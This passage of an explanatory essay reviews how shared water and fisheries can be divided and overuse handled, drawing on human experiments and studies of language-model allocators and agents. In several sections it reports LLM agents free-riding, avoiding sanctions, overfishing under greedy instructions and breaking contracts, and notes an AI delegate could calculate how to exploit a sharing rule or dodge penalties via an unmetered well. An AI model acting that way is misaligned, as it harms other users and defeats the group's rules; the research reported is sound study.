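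Asking farmers to be altruistic was much less effective. The researchers also had three language models play the farmers in two versions of the simulation, with instructions to be selfish, balanced or altruistic. The poorest household ended in debt in all 18 combinations. These models were fairly small or old, and the farmers who succeeded under the charge were equations that responded to it perfectly, which real farmers won't do. Still, the comparison favours changing what upstream users pay over appealing to their goodwill.

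Colorado's system handles the upstream problem fairly well because priority depends on the date of a water right rather than location. A downstream farmer with an older right can have state officials order upstream users with newer rights to let the water pass.

### The household that needs water to live

A cut of 29 per cent means a smaller crop for the large farm, but it might leave the household with too little water to drink and wash. Proportional cuts ignore this difference. Equal losses are worse, because 4 units are most of what the household has.

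Capped equal shares give the household all 5 units, but only because 5 is less than an equal share. If the reservoir could supply just 20 units, each user would get 4. It is safer to set aside what people need to live before dividing the rest, as the table's fourth rule does for everyone. Limiting that guarantee to drinking and washing, and leaving the farms' crops to the second stage, would use less water.

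Rules based on prior use protect basic household needs poorly. Colorado's constitution puts household water ahead of other uses in a shortage, but the state's courts have required towns to pay holders of older rights before taking their water. A town can usually afford that, but a poor household with a recent well may not be able to.

### The newcomer with no history

Now a sixth user arrives and asks for 10 units. Under capped equal shares, the household keeps its 5 units and everyone else, including the newcomer, gets 9. Proportional cuts give her 6.3. Prior use gives her nothing in a dry year unless she buys an older right, and a strict contribution rule gives her nothing until she has worked on the canal.

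It seems harsh to deny a newcomer water because of when she was born or moved in. But if every arrival can claim an equal share, people will keep arriving until the shares are hardly worth having, as boats kept joining Gordon's fishery. A group can avoid both outcomes by controlling who joins and then treating new members like old ones, perhaps after a season of work on the canal.

### How language models divide things

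Each of these rules can be written in a few lines of code, but a district might still be tempted to let a language model decide case by case. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models in that role, telling them to be fair and efficient but giving them no rule for how to do it.

Each model played the mayor of a small town and assigned tasks one at a time to 12 residents, which were smaller language models of varying ability. The tasks were mathematics problems and research questions, and a resident earned a commission for every task, whether or not the work succeeded. The researchers created 63 sequences of 50 tasks, arranged so that the same residents tended to do best throughout a sequence. After each assignment, the mayor saw the residents' records and the current levels of inequality and return.

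The score was

(1 − Gini coefficient) × return

The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has received the same number of tasks and approaches 1 when one resident has received them all. The return is the number of tasks completed for a given amount of computing. The researchers tested simple rules for comparison.

| Allocator | Equality (1 − Gini) | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever has received the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
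| Residents with the best returns so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High, the worst model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

(The scores differ a little from the product of the two columns, presumably because they are averages over many runs.)

The first two rules beat all 20 models, and choosing at random beat 15 of them. Shi, Ma and colleagues conclude that most models lean utilitarian, meaning they favour total output over equality. But many may simply have been poor at the job. A mayor who sacrifices equality for output should achieve high output, yet no model's return exceeded 69.46, little more than half of what the efficiency rule achieved. One likely cause, based on the researchers' analysis, is that some of the strongest general-purpose models, including GPT-5-High, relied heavily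 on the ability ratings they received at the start, even when the residents' actual results were different.

The models' allocations were also easy to change through the prompt. When the researchers threatened ten of the models with penalties for high inequality, equality rose by 0.08 on average and the return fell by about 6. If a sentence in the prompt can change the shares that much, a district should worry about who writes the prompt.

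The benchmark is very different from managing a reservoir because its residents had no needs and made no requests, and giving out a task today did not leave fewer for tomorrow. The scoring formula reflects a judgement about how much equality is worth, and a different formula could change the rankings. Developers have also released much stronger models since. The comparison with a one-line rule is still a good test to repeat with any new model before letting it divide something that matters.

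A delegate must also decide whether its user's share is acceptable. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compares language models' answers with those of 150 people who had each judged ten divisions of treasure among four pirates. The models were stricter than the people, readily accepting divisions in which no pirate would prefer another's share but often rejecting those that met only a weaker standard. When everyone's share was visible, people found these weaker divisions acceptable 86 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.6-Terra 19 per cent.

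The wording of the question also changed how the models reasoned. Han and colleagues examined the reasoning of three models, which usually checked a share against a standard of fairness when asked whether it was acceptable, but mostly reasoned about their own gain when asked whether they would like to swap. A delegate this strict could reject a drought agreement that its farmer would gladly have signed. The study did not test need, merit or past use, so its results don't show how the same models would treat the household or the newcomer.

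A district can also try to find out which principle a model follows before using it. *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation* (Becquey, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that has a model repeatedly choose between two outcomes and infers from those choices how it combines people's benefits. The possibilities range from adding the benefits up, through multiplying them, to considering only the worst-off person. The experiments found informative differences between models, which is a good reason not to leave the choice of principle to whichever model the district buys.

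For most shared resources, it is probably better if the users choose the rule, an ordinary program calculates the shares, and a language model explains the result and takes complaints. The rule can change from season to season, since a group might prefer equal shares when the stock is low and larger shares for those who contribute more when it is high.

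## An AI manager tested with human players

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to divide a shared pool among four people and tested it on human players. The network learned to favour contributors when the pool was low and to share more equally when the pool was full, which worked better than sharing equally when resources were scarce. The researchers, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, then wrote a short formula that does much the same, and players preferred it to the network.

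### The game

Players read that a manager controls a field of flowers, which represents the shared pool. The pool starts at its maximum of 200 units. In each round the manager divides it among four players, who keep some of what they receive and return the rest. The units they keep count towards their pay. Returned units grow by 40 per cent and go back into the pool. The players can't talk, vote or punish one another, so the manager can persuade them to return units only through how it divides the pool.

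If *R* is the pool, *eᵢ* the amount player *i* receives, *cᵢ* the amount she returns and *r* the growth rate of 0.4, the next round's pool is

*R* − Σ*e* + (1 + *r*)Σ*c*

or 200, whichever is smaller. The symbol Σ means the total over all four players. An empty pool can't recover.

Suppose the manager splits a full pool equally among the four players, giving each 50 units. If each returns 36 and keeps 14, the 144 returned units grow to just over 200, and the players can repeat this indefinitely. They can keep about 29 per cent of a pool of any size without shrinking it, because the other 71 per cent grows back to the original amount.

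But a player who keeps all 50 units gains 36 at once. The pool falls to about 151, so her next equal share is 38 instead of 50. Each unit she returns becomes 1.4 units, but she gets back only a quarter of that, 0.35. She has much the same reason to keep her units as the fisher who could expect 0.4 tons back for each ton she left in the lake.

### Equal, proportional and mixed shares

Koster and colleagues compared the network with three fixed rules. All three start with equal shares and then use one formula:

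*eᵢ* = *w* × *R*/4 + (1 − *w*) × *R* × *cᵢ*/Σ*c*

Here *c* is what players returned in the previous round, and *w* is the weight on equality. Say the players each receive 50 units in the first round and return 40, 30, 30 and 0. The 100 returned units grow to 140, which the rules divide as follows.

| Rule | Weight *w* | Returned 40 | Returned 30 | Returned 30 | Returned 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
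| Equal | 1 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Mixed | 0.5 | 45.5 | 38.5 | 38.5 | 17.5 |
| Proportional | 0 | 56 | 42 | 42 | 0 |

Proportional shares remove the temptation to live off the other players' contributions. As long as the pool is below 200, each player receives 1.4 times what she returned, as if she had a private account. But a player who returns nothing in one round receives nothing in the next, so she has nothing to return and receives nothing in any later round.

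A player who regularly keeps a little too much drops out more slowly. If she keeps 40 per cent every round, her allocation shrinks by at least 16 per cent a round and is below one unit by round 24. The game accepts only whole units, so she can't return anything and is out for good.

### How the researchers trained the manager

Training by trial and error takes far more games than people can play, so the researchers had the manager practise on simulated players. They worked in four steps:

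1. They recorded 537 games in which people played under random divisions, under fixed rules with various weights, and under early versions of the network.
2. They trained other neural networks to imitate those people. Each simulated player received the information a person would see, namely the current allocations, the previous round's returns and the size of the pool, and predicted how much that person would return. It also had a memory of earlier rounds.
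3. They trained the manager in games with the simulated players by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. The score was the total number of units the four players kept over 40 rounds.
4. They tested the finished manager on new people.

Equality was not part of the score. A manager could in principle have scored well while one player kept everything.

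The team had used a similar method in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), where players received fresh money every round and the manager's score was the number of votes it won from them. Of 244 players who compared the AI manager with human referees who had each trained for about an hour, 62.4 per cent preferred the AI. Another 736 people compared it with a manager trained on simulated players who maximised their own earnings, and 57.2 per cent preferred the original, which was trained on imitations of people. That advantage disappeared when all four players received the same amount of money, so it is unclear how much training on imitations of people mattered in the pool game, where everyone starts equal.

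In *Deep mechanism design*, a review of this kind of research, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) point out that imitation also has a circular problem. Building a good manager requires accurate simulated players, but the only people available to imitate have played under other, possibly worse, managers. This mattered little in the pool game, where the simulated games closely matched those of new human groups, even under a rule that none of the imitated people had played.

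### The first experiment

The first experiment had 640 participants in 160 groups, with 40 groups under each rule. Each game lasted 40 rounds, though the players didn't know that in advance.

| Manager | Games in which at least one player lasted to the end | Games in which all four lasted | Gini coefficient of units kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed shares | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
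| Proportional shares | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| Learned manager | 65% | about 36% | just over 0.2 |

The learned manager produced about 150 per cent more surplus (the units players kept) than the proportional rule, which had the highest surplus of the three fixed rules. It also produced less inequality than the proportional rule. The equal and mixed rules had the lowest Gini coefficients, mainly because most of their games collapsed and nobody got much.

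The learned manager kept all four players in the game only slightly more often than mixed shares did, in about 36 per cent of games compared with 30 per cent. With 40 groups per rule, that is a difference of about two games, which could easily be luck. Its advantage was clearer for the pool, which survived more than twice as often as under mixed shares. But in nearly 30 per cent of the learned manager's games, the pool survived while at least one player was receiving nothing by the end.

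The researchers also let simulated players continue for up to 1,000 rounds. The pool lasted 271 rounds on average under the learned manager, 105 under proportional shares and 32 under equal shares. The learned manager's results varied widely between games, with a standard deviation of 251 rounds.

### What the manager learned to do

The manager divided the pool unequally when it was low and more equally as it filled. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, an earlier version of the paper, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) tested this by feeding the manager false readings of the pool and changing nothing else. The manager behaved much like the proportional rule when the reading was 90 per cent too low, and shared more equally when the reading was too high.

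This policy makes sense given how the pool grows. Units grow only if somebody returns them, so the quickest way to rebuild a small pool is to give most of it to the people who return the most. Once the pool is full, anything they return beyond what it needs is wasted because the pool can't rise above 200, so including someone who keeps more than her share does the group little harm. This kind of waste occurred in simulated games with proportional shares, where a player left alone with the pool tended to return more than necessary.

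The manager also excluded players who returned little, but usually for only about one to five rounds. It then tended to make them a fairly generous offer. The proportional rule has no way to readmit excluded players. Koster and colleagues compare the manager's behaviour to forgiving strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which punish a defection but soon cooperate again.

They also found that a player's allocation was most closely related to what she returned in the same round, and they concluded that the manager used generous offers to coax people into returning units. Some of that relationship is automatic, since nobody can return more than she has received. The brief exclusions are better evidence that the manager gave people a second chance.

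### A rule short enough to explain

A trained network is hard to explain to the people whose shares it decides. Koster and colleagues therefore went back to the formula for fixed rules and let the weight on equality depend on the pool:

*w* = (*R*/200)²²

The researchers tested a wide range of exponents on the simulated players and chose 22 because it gave the highest surplus. An exponent this high makes the weight fall very quickly as the pool drops below its maximum.

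| Pool *R* | Weight on equality *w* | Allocation for a player who returned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50 |
| 190 | about 0.32 | 15.4 |
| 170 | about 0.03 | 1.2 |
| 150 | about 0.002 | 0.07 |

When the pool holds less than about 169 units, a player who returned nothing gets less than one unit and is in effect excluded. With a lower exponent, the rule would readmit excluded players while the pool was still small, and their allocations would be too small for them to participate properly.

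In the earlier example, one player kept all 50 units and left a pool of 140. Under this rule, the other three now receive practically everything. If they return 80 per cent of it each round, she misses two rounds while the pool grows to 157 and then to 176, at which point she receives about 2.5 units. A round later the pool is near 194 and she receives about 25, even if she has still returned nothing.

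But if the other three return only the 71 per cent needed to keep the pool steady, it stays at 140 and she remains excluded. Her readmission depends on how much the others return, and she cannot speed it up because she has nothing to return herself. Anyone adapting the rule for a real resource should give excluded users some way to earn readmission.

### Why players preferred the simple rule

The second experiment compared the simple rule, the learned manager and proportional shares, using 40 new groups for each. The simple rule and the learned manager both produced more surplus than proportional shares, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Inequality among players was lowest under the simple rule.

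The researchers then retrained the manager on data from 990 games, including games played under the simple rule and the first learned manager. A third experiment compared the retrained manager with the simple rule, using 80 groups for each. The retrained manager produced more surplus, but again with more inequality. Players still preferred the simple rule, rating it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were more willing to play with it again.

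The most obvious explanation for the ratings is that the researchers had explained the simple rule to its players. Those players read that the manager would give to everyone when there were many flowers and favour those who had returned the most when there were few. Players with the learned manager read only a deliberately vague statement that it aimed to make all of them as much money as possible. The ratings therefore partly reflect how much each group was told.

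The comparison is still informative, because nobody could have described the network as briefly and accurately as the simple rule. But the simple rule also produced more equal results and was less likely to cut off a player who had just returned a lot. Koster and colleagues found that the learned managers sometimes cut off such players, which must have baffled them. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Each player also rated only the manager she had played with, so nobody tried both and chose between them.

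For an irrigation district, the simple rule seems the better choice. The district would give up a little surplus, but farmers could check the rule with a calculator and argue about it at a meeting. The network would still have been useful, because the researchers found the rule by studying its behavior.

A fourth experiment tested whether users learn to behave well under a learned manager over time. In it, 80 groups played three games in a row, half with the retrained manager and half under proportional shares. Each game lasted at least 25 rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. The players under proportional shares read that the field would last indefinitely if everyone kept 29 per cent. Even so, the retrained manager's groups earned more in all three games. Their surplus rose from the first game to the third, while the surplus of the groups under proportional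 shares fell. The experiment did not include the simple rule, so nobody knows whether its results would also improve with practice.

### How far the results carry over to a real resource

In the game, players choose how much to return from an allocation, whereas a fisher or a farmer chooses how much to take. Koster and colleagues suggest thinking of the manager as setting quotas. This interpretation is reasonable when the manager controls all access to the resource, as it does in the experiment, but many real managers lack such control.

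The game also provides little evidence about how much of a resource to use, because units left in the pool don't grow the way fish left in a lake breed. The manager could hold some units back but had little reason to, and the best fixed rules in the early trials always handed out everything. The results are therefore about how to divide a resource so that people help maintain it.

Exclusion is the most troubling part of the method. A player who received nothing for three rounds lost the chance to earn a small amount of money, since the 14 units each player could sustainably keep in a round were worth about 11 pence. A household excluded from a water supply for three weeks would be in serious danger, and training a manager to maximise the group's total would not give that harm any special weight. A district that used a similar rule should apply it only to the water left after each household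 has received a guaranteed minimum.

Users may also learn to exploit the rule. Suppose three players always return 80 per cent of what they receive under the simple rule, and the fourth never returns anything. The pool keeps recovering, and the rule then readmits her. In the long run she averages about 20 units a round, while each of the others keeps about 11. If the three return only 72 per cent, she gets little more than 1. Free-riding therefore benefits her only when the others are generous, and real people would probably become less generous once they noticed. But an AI delegate could do this calculation before the first round, and the experiments tested only people. Tacchetti and colleagues warn more generally that these methods offer no guarantee against strategic users. They add that people who know their behaviour will train a manager may act differently to influence the result.

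All the participants came from the United Kingdom and the United States, and people elsewhere may have different ideas about what a fair manager does. The researchers recorded no ages, genders or other personal details. In the 2022 study, Koster and colleagues wrote that their results did not imply support for "AI government", and the 2025 review describes the field as largely at the stage of proving that the idea can work.

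### From one pool to a network of pools

Many resources consist of several small pools with overlapping groups of users, such as wells that serve neighbouring farms. Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) extended the idea to this case in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, using a simulation without human players. Each of 50 simulated individuals has a pool that she shares with those linked to her. Those who cooperate contribute to every pool they belong to, and the contributions grow by 50 per cent, up to a limit. Individuals tend to copy neighbours who are earning more. Anyone whose savings fall below a minimum can't contribute until their savings recover.

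Equal shares again led to collapse, with almost nobody cooperating. Proportional shares kept about half the population cooperating, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. A learned planner, which divided every pool but couldn't tell anyone whether to cooperate, did much better. In networks where a few individuals had many links, it raised cooperation to nearly 100 per cent over 200 rounds, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3.

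The planner never reached 90 per cent cooperation in eight training runs without guidance, or in another eight in which it began by imitating equal and proportional shares. When Oin and colleagues added the simple rule from the human experiments, with an exponent of 13 instead of 22, it succeeded in seven runs out of eight.

They also reduced the planner to a simpler rule. On new networks and over 20,000 rounds, the planner's results deteriorated in two of the four types of network, while the simpler rule kept cooperation high in all four. The rule depends on how many links each pool's owner has and how much the people around the pool have saved. It divides most pools mainly in proportion to contributions. For well-connected owners' pools, it gives more weight to equal shares, which keeps those owners from accumulating too much. Owners with few links sometimes keep a larger part of their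 own pools.

The network planner responds to scarcity differently from the manager in the human experiments. In networks where everyone has the same number of links, the planner put about 40 per cent weight on equal shares in the poorest neighbourhoods, but only 4 per cent in slightly richer ones. The simple rule for the four-player game puts almost no weight on equality when the pool is low. The comparison is inexact, because the first measure is people's savings and the second is the size of the pool, but the planner and the rule probably differ because savings affect contributions only in the network game. Someone who runs out of savings in that game can no longer contribute, so helping her protects future contributions. In the four-player game, people contribute only from what they have just received.

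Being strict when a resource is low may therefore work only if users can survive a bad spell and come back. A farmer who loses her seed or her pump in a drought can't contribute next season, even if she wants to. The network result is weaker evidence than the human experiments, because the individuals in the network copy one another by a fixed formula and their links never change. But it is still a good reason to test any such rule on users who can go broke before letting it control farmers' water.

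## Responding to users who take too much

The managers in the flower-field game responded to how much each player gave back, whatever her reasons, but on a real lake the reasons matter. Suppose the five fishers have agreed to take 10 tons each and one of them is recorded as landing 20. She may be cheating, but she may also have misread the limit, joined last week, or had no other way to feed her children. It's also possible that she landed only 10 tons and the scale was faulty.

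A defector is a user who knowingly takes more, or gives back less, than the group's rule allows. Nobody can defect under open access, because there is no rule to break. The farmer who drew 30 megalitres in the drought used too much water, but she did not defect, because her district had never told her to use less. GovSim's agents were not defecting either when they emptied the lake in the first month, because they had not yet agreed on anything.

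### Finding out what happened

An AI that sees a catch of 20 tons should first ask the fisher about it, which takes almost no effort. It can then check her answer against other evidence.

- The record may be wrong. If she really took 20 tons and the others took 10 each, the lake will hold 80 tons next month. If it holds 100, the scale is the likelier culprit. A low stock proves less, since somebody else may have taken the fish. If a buyer's receipt shows 10 tons, she deserves a corrected record and no penalty at all.
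- She may have made a mistake. The AI can look up which limit it last sent her, when it sent it, and whether her earlier catches were within the rule. She should give back the extra fish, because she had the benefit of them, but a penalty on top would achieve little.
- She may be new. Her joining date and any record of someone explaining the rule will show this. She needs the explanation more than a fine. In Curvo and colleagues' mixed groups, a weaker agent that overfished in the first month complied once the others proposed a limit.
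- She may have been desperate. She then broke the rule knowingly and fits the definition of a defector, but a person who takes water because her family has none should get help first and repay when she can. It would be better to let users take an emergency amount openly and report it within a day, so that nobody has to break a rule to survive.
- She may have cheated. The best evidence is that she did it again after a clear warning, or that she hid it. Someone who lands 20 tons and reports 10 evidently knew the limit.

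Even good meters sometimes report overuse wrongly. Imagine a canal with 100 farms, one of which takes too much each month. If each meter wrongly reports overuse 2 per cent of the time, the AI will flag the real overuser and, on average, about two farms that did nothing wrong. Waiting for a second report the following month would prevent most of these mistakes, because random errors almost never affect the same farm twice in a row. A broken meter will repeat its error, though, so somebody should inspect the meter after the first report.

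### Making up for 10 extra tons

Suppose the fisher did take 20 tons. The total catch was 60 tons, the same as when all five took 12 each, so the lake again holds 80. For it to refill, the group must take 30 tons next month instead of 50, giving up 20 tons because she took 10 extra.

She can't make up that loss in one month, because the catch has to fall by 20 tons and she can give up at most her own 10. If she takes nothing while the other four take their usual 10 each, 40 tons remain and the lake holds 80 again the next month, and it would stay at that level for as long as they kept this up. The others therefore have to cut back for a month too, whatever they decide to do about her.

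The table compares the possible responses. Each entry gives her catch, then the catch of each of the other four fishers, in tons. The total includes the month she overfished. If everyone had kept to the rule, each fisher would have caught 30 tons over the three months.

| Response | Next month | Month after | Three-month total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five share the cut | 6 / 6 | 10 / 10 | 36 / 26 |
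| She skips one month | 0 / 7.5 | 10 / 10 | 30 / 27.5 |
| She skips two months | 0 / 7.5 | 0 / 12.5 | 20 / 30 |
| The others exclude her for good | 0 / 7.5 | 0 / 12.5 | 20 / 30 |

If all five fishers share the cut, the one who overfished ends up 6 tons ahead and each of the others ends up 4 tons behind. Sharing the cut is reasonable when nobody knows who overfished, or when she did it in an emergency, but as a general policy it makes cheating profitable.

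If she skips one month, she ends up with the same 30 tons as if she had obeyed the rule, which seems about right for an honest mistake. But the other four are still 2.5 tons short each. To make up their loss, she has to skip a second month, giving up 20 tons in total for the 10 she took. She may not be able to live without fish for that long. An allocator could instead halve her catch for four months, which restores the same 20 tons and leaves her 5 a month.

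For the first three months, permanent exclusion looks the same as full repayment. After that, exclusion lets each of the other fishers keep an extra 2.5 tons a month for as long as they fish. Because they gain from finding her guilty, they should not be the only judges of whether she cheated.

### Fines and conversation among people

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested whether talking and fines could reduce overuse in a laboratory game. Eight people divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared pool that paid less per token the more the group put in. Putting tokens into the pool was the equivalent of fishing. The group would earn the most with 36 tokens in the pool, but theory predicted that self-interested players would put in 64, which yields only about 40 per cent of the greatest possible gain. Players who could neither talk nor fine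 each other put in even more than 64.

After ten rounds, some groups could talk face to face. Their promises were not binding, and they saw only the group's total, so they could not tell who had broken one. They often kept their promises anyway and earned much more. Other groups could not talk, but each player could pay a fee to fine another. The fines reduced overuse, but players imposed so many that the cost of fining substantially reduced the group's earnings. Players mostly fined those who had overused the pool, but a few fines seem to have been revenge against people who had used it sparingly.

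Groups that talked and then chose to adopt their own fines did best, earning 90 per cent of the optimum even after paying the fines. They had few defections to punish, though groups willing to adopt such a system may have been more cooperative to begin with.

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, showed that people readily pay to punish free-riders. Each of four players received 20 tokens a round and could contribute them to a project that paid every player 0.4 tokens for each token contributed. If all four contributed everything, each earned 32 tokens. If one player kept her tokens while the others contributed theirs, she earned 44 and they earned 24 each. Players could then pay to reduce one another's earnings. They punished free-riders heavily, although they gained nothing material from it, and gave the harshest punishments to those who fell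 furthest below the group's standard. The threat of punishment could make cooperation almost complete.

But people sometimes punish the wrong person. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a ten-round version of the game with 16 groups of participants around the world. Some groups punished only those who contributed little, but others punished the most generous contributors just as much, which in some places wiped out the benefit of punishment. Otto, in *The cultural foundations of cooperation enforcement*, notes that societies enforce cooperation in vastly different ways, so a system of fines that works in one country may fail in another.

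Nikiforakis (2008) found that the prospect of retaliation deters people from punishing free-riders. In experiments such as one by Ambrus and Greiner (2012), penalties meant for free-riders could also land on cooperators because players had an imperfect view of what others had contributed.

Fines that users impose on each other may also work less well for a fishery than for a simple public project, where each extra token contributed always brings the same return. In *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, Cason and Gangadharan (2016) tested punishment in a game where the return varied, which they consider more realistic. Punishment raised neither cooperation nor the yield, whether or not players could also talk. Letting players talk was significantly more effective than punishment.

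Outside enforcement can also work poorly. Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (2000) had Colombian villagers decide how much time to spend harvesting from a forest. Players in five villages could talk to each other, while players in five others faced an official limit, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection each round and a penalty for exceeding the limit. Those under the limit harvested more than those who could talk.

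An AI allocator should therefore probably not let users fine each other. It can instead help them discuss and agree on a rule and its penalties, then apply those penalties to users who, according to its records, break the rule. Users then don't have to spend their own resources on punishing others and have much less opportunity for revenge, but accurate records become more important.

### Why penalties should start small

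When Ostrom and her colleagues coded 47 irrigation systems and 44 groups of fishers, they found none that used a grim trigger, in which everybody stops cooperating for good after a single violation. That threat kept the five fishers cooperating in the original lake example. Real communities more often start with a mild warning, such as a knot of rope tied around a Maine lobster buoy.

It makes sense to start with a light penalty, because a first violation may be a mistake or a bad reading. A light penalty does little harm if the user is innocent. It also keeps the user in business, which matters because a fisher who has lost her boat can't repay anybody. Koster and colleagues' learned manager similarly excluded low contributors for only a few rounds at a time. A second violation after a clear warning is much stronger evidence of deliberate overuse.

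If the fisher gets only a warning and everybody shares the cut, she is 6 tons better off for having cheated. Users should therefore have to make up the excess from the first violation, and only the additional penalty should start at zero and grow with further violations.

Whether repayment deters her depends on the chance of detection. If she has to skip two months, she ends up 10 tons worse off than an honest fisher. If nobody identifies her and all five share the cut, she ends up 6 tons better off. On average, she gains from cheating if the chance of detection is below 3 in 8. At the Colombian villagers' 1 in 16 chance, she would have to lose 90 tons when caught, or nine months of her ordinary catch, to cancel that gain. An AI that weighs every catch misses very little cheating, so it can keep penalties mild.

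Starting with small penalties is a poor strategy when a single violation can do permanent damage, for example because a fish stock is close to the level from which it can't recover. In that situation, the group has to prevent the first violation.

### When the user is an AI agent

Piatti and colleagues tested how a GovSim group copes with a greedy member. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a pattern of sharing. A fifth then joined, with instructions to maximise its own profit and disregard the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3 per cent in the ordinary runs to 33.3 per cent, and the average run shortened from 9.3 months to 6.6. Each agent's average catch fell from 66 units to 34.8, and the Gini coefficient rose from about 0.06 to 0.28.

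The drop in survival amounts to three of 15 runs, with five runs in each of three scenarios, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The newcomer was greedy, but it also had not seen the group's earlier history. The original agents could only talk to it, which was sometimes enough to restrain it. In one run, it harvested heavily in its first month and then cut back after the others explained their limit.

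*Corrupted by Reasoning* describes how agents behave when they can choose whether to be subject to sanctions. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups and decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Contributions grew by 60 per cent, and the group's members split the result equally. In one group, members could also reward each other or spend 1 token to take 3 from somebody else.

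OpenAI's o1-mini, which was trained to reason at length, joined the group with sanctions only 28 per cent of the time and contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 69 per cent of its decisions. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, which had no such training, joined that group 99.6 per cent of the time and contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than people did in the experiment on which the game was based. Reasoning did not always have this effect. OpenAI's o3-mini, set to medium reasoning effort, joined the group with sanctions in every round and never free-rode, though it contributed only 11 tokens on average.

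Agents that accepted sanctions seldom used them harshly. People in the original experiment imposed 1.66 penalties for every reward, while no model imposed more than 0.88, and GPT-4o imposed almost none. The cooperative models might have cooperated even without the threat of penalties. All these models are now old, but one result probably matters for newer agents too: a penalty for taking too much water from the canal has no effect on a delegate that can pump from an unmetered well instead.

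### Preventing overuse instead of punishing it

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of getting selfish agents to cooperate. They told six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, to maximise their own points in four small games. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.07 without any of these methods. Only GPT-4o, an older model, cooperated with any regularity.

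The score rose to between 0.23 and 0.32 when agents saw their new opponents' past behaviour, to 0.59 when they played repeatedly against the same opponent, to 0.70 with mediation and to 0.80 with contracts.

The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest of the four games. Two players who cooperate get 2 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, she gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Under a contract, both players can agree that a lone defector gives the other player 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0, so cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does. With mediation, a player can let a neutral program choose her move. The program might cooperate for both players if both use it, and defect on her behalf if only she does. She can then offer to cooperate without the risk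 that the other player defects while she cooperates.

The penalty in this example's contract differs from the fines in the human experiments because both players accept it beforehand, it takes effect automatically, and nobody has to pay to impose it.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population that shifts towards whichever models earn the most. The score rose to at least 0.99 with repetition, mediation or contracts, and fell to 0.02 without them. The same kind of pressure had eliminated restraint in Willis and colleagues' unregulated commons. With suitable rules, users who care only about results may end up choosing cooperative software.

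*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested fines, which CoopEval did not. Ng and Shen had 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3 trade three goods for 200 rounds. An agent could take another's goods without delivering its own. After 50 rounds with no outright cheats, Ng and Shen added programs that always cheated, in three batches, until there were 16. The table gives the average honest agent's benefit under each arrangement. The agents could also talk to each other under every arrangement.

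| Arrangement | First 50 rounds, no added cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A mediator can carry out both sides of a trade | 359 | 1,556 |
| Agents can cut ties with partners | 339 | 1,352 |
| A regulator warns, then fines, then suspends | 318 | 1,288 |
| Talk only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
| A court hears complaints for a fee | 206 | 852 |
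| Agents pay to fine one another | 189 | 685 |

Mediation did best because neither side could cheat once both had handed a trade to the mediator. Fines between agents did worst. Ng and Shen say that agents left the cost of fining to others, but this can't be the whole explanation. If hardly any agents had paid to fine others, the results should have resembled those for talk only, yet the benefit was already 40 per cent lower before cheats were added. The agents may have wasted resources on fines or become less willing to trade.

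The regulator came closest to graduated sanctions. It issued a warning, then fines of 2, 4 and 6 points, and finally a three-round suspension. The agents did slightly better with it than with talk alone, and their gains were more equal than under any other arrangement. Penalties from a neutral program evidently did less harm than penalties that agents imposed on each other. But Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once, so small differences mean little.

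Contracts did much worse here than in CoopEval, probably because they took more effort. CoopEval's agents voted once on a contract for the whole game. The traders had to negotiate a new one for each deal, many never signed, and they broke 21 per cent of the contracts that came due. An irrigation district would do better with one agreement for the season than with a new negotiation each time someone opens a gate.

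In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) tested a system they had designed in a simulated town of Grok agents. They found that blocking crimes stopped them completely, whereas sanctions did not change the behaviour of the agents that received them.

None of these games has a stock that shrinks when people overuse it, so prevention looks less valuable in them than it would be on a lake. A penalty can take away a fisher's gain, but it can't restore the fish in time for next month. On a canal, the nearest equivalent to the mediator is a gate that lets through no more than the agreed amount of water. Its main drawback is that it also stops a farmer who needs extra water to put out a crop fire. The gate therefore needs an emergency override that anyone can use immediately but must explain afterwards.

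### Whether to treat people and software alike

The same limit and the same repayment should apply whether a farmer takes too much water herself or her software delegate does. If the delegate takes 10 megalitres too many, she has had the water even if she didn't tell it to. If she could keep the extra water by blaming the software, farmers would want software that made such mistakes. Any response beyond repayment should depend on who can change the behaviour.

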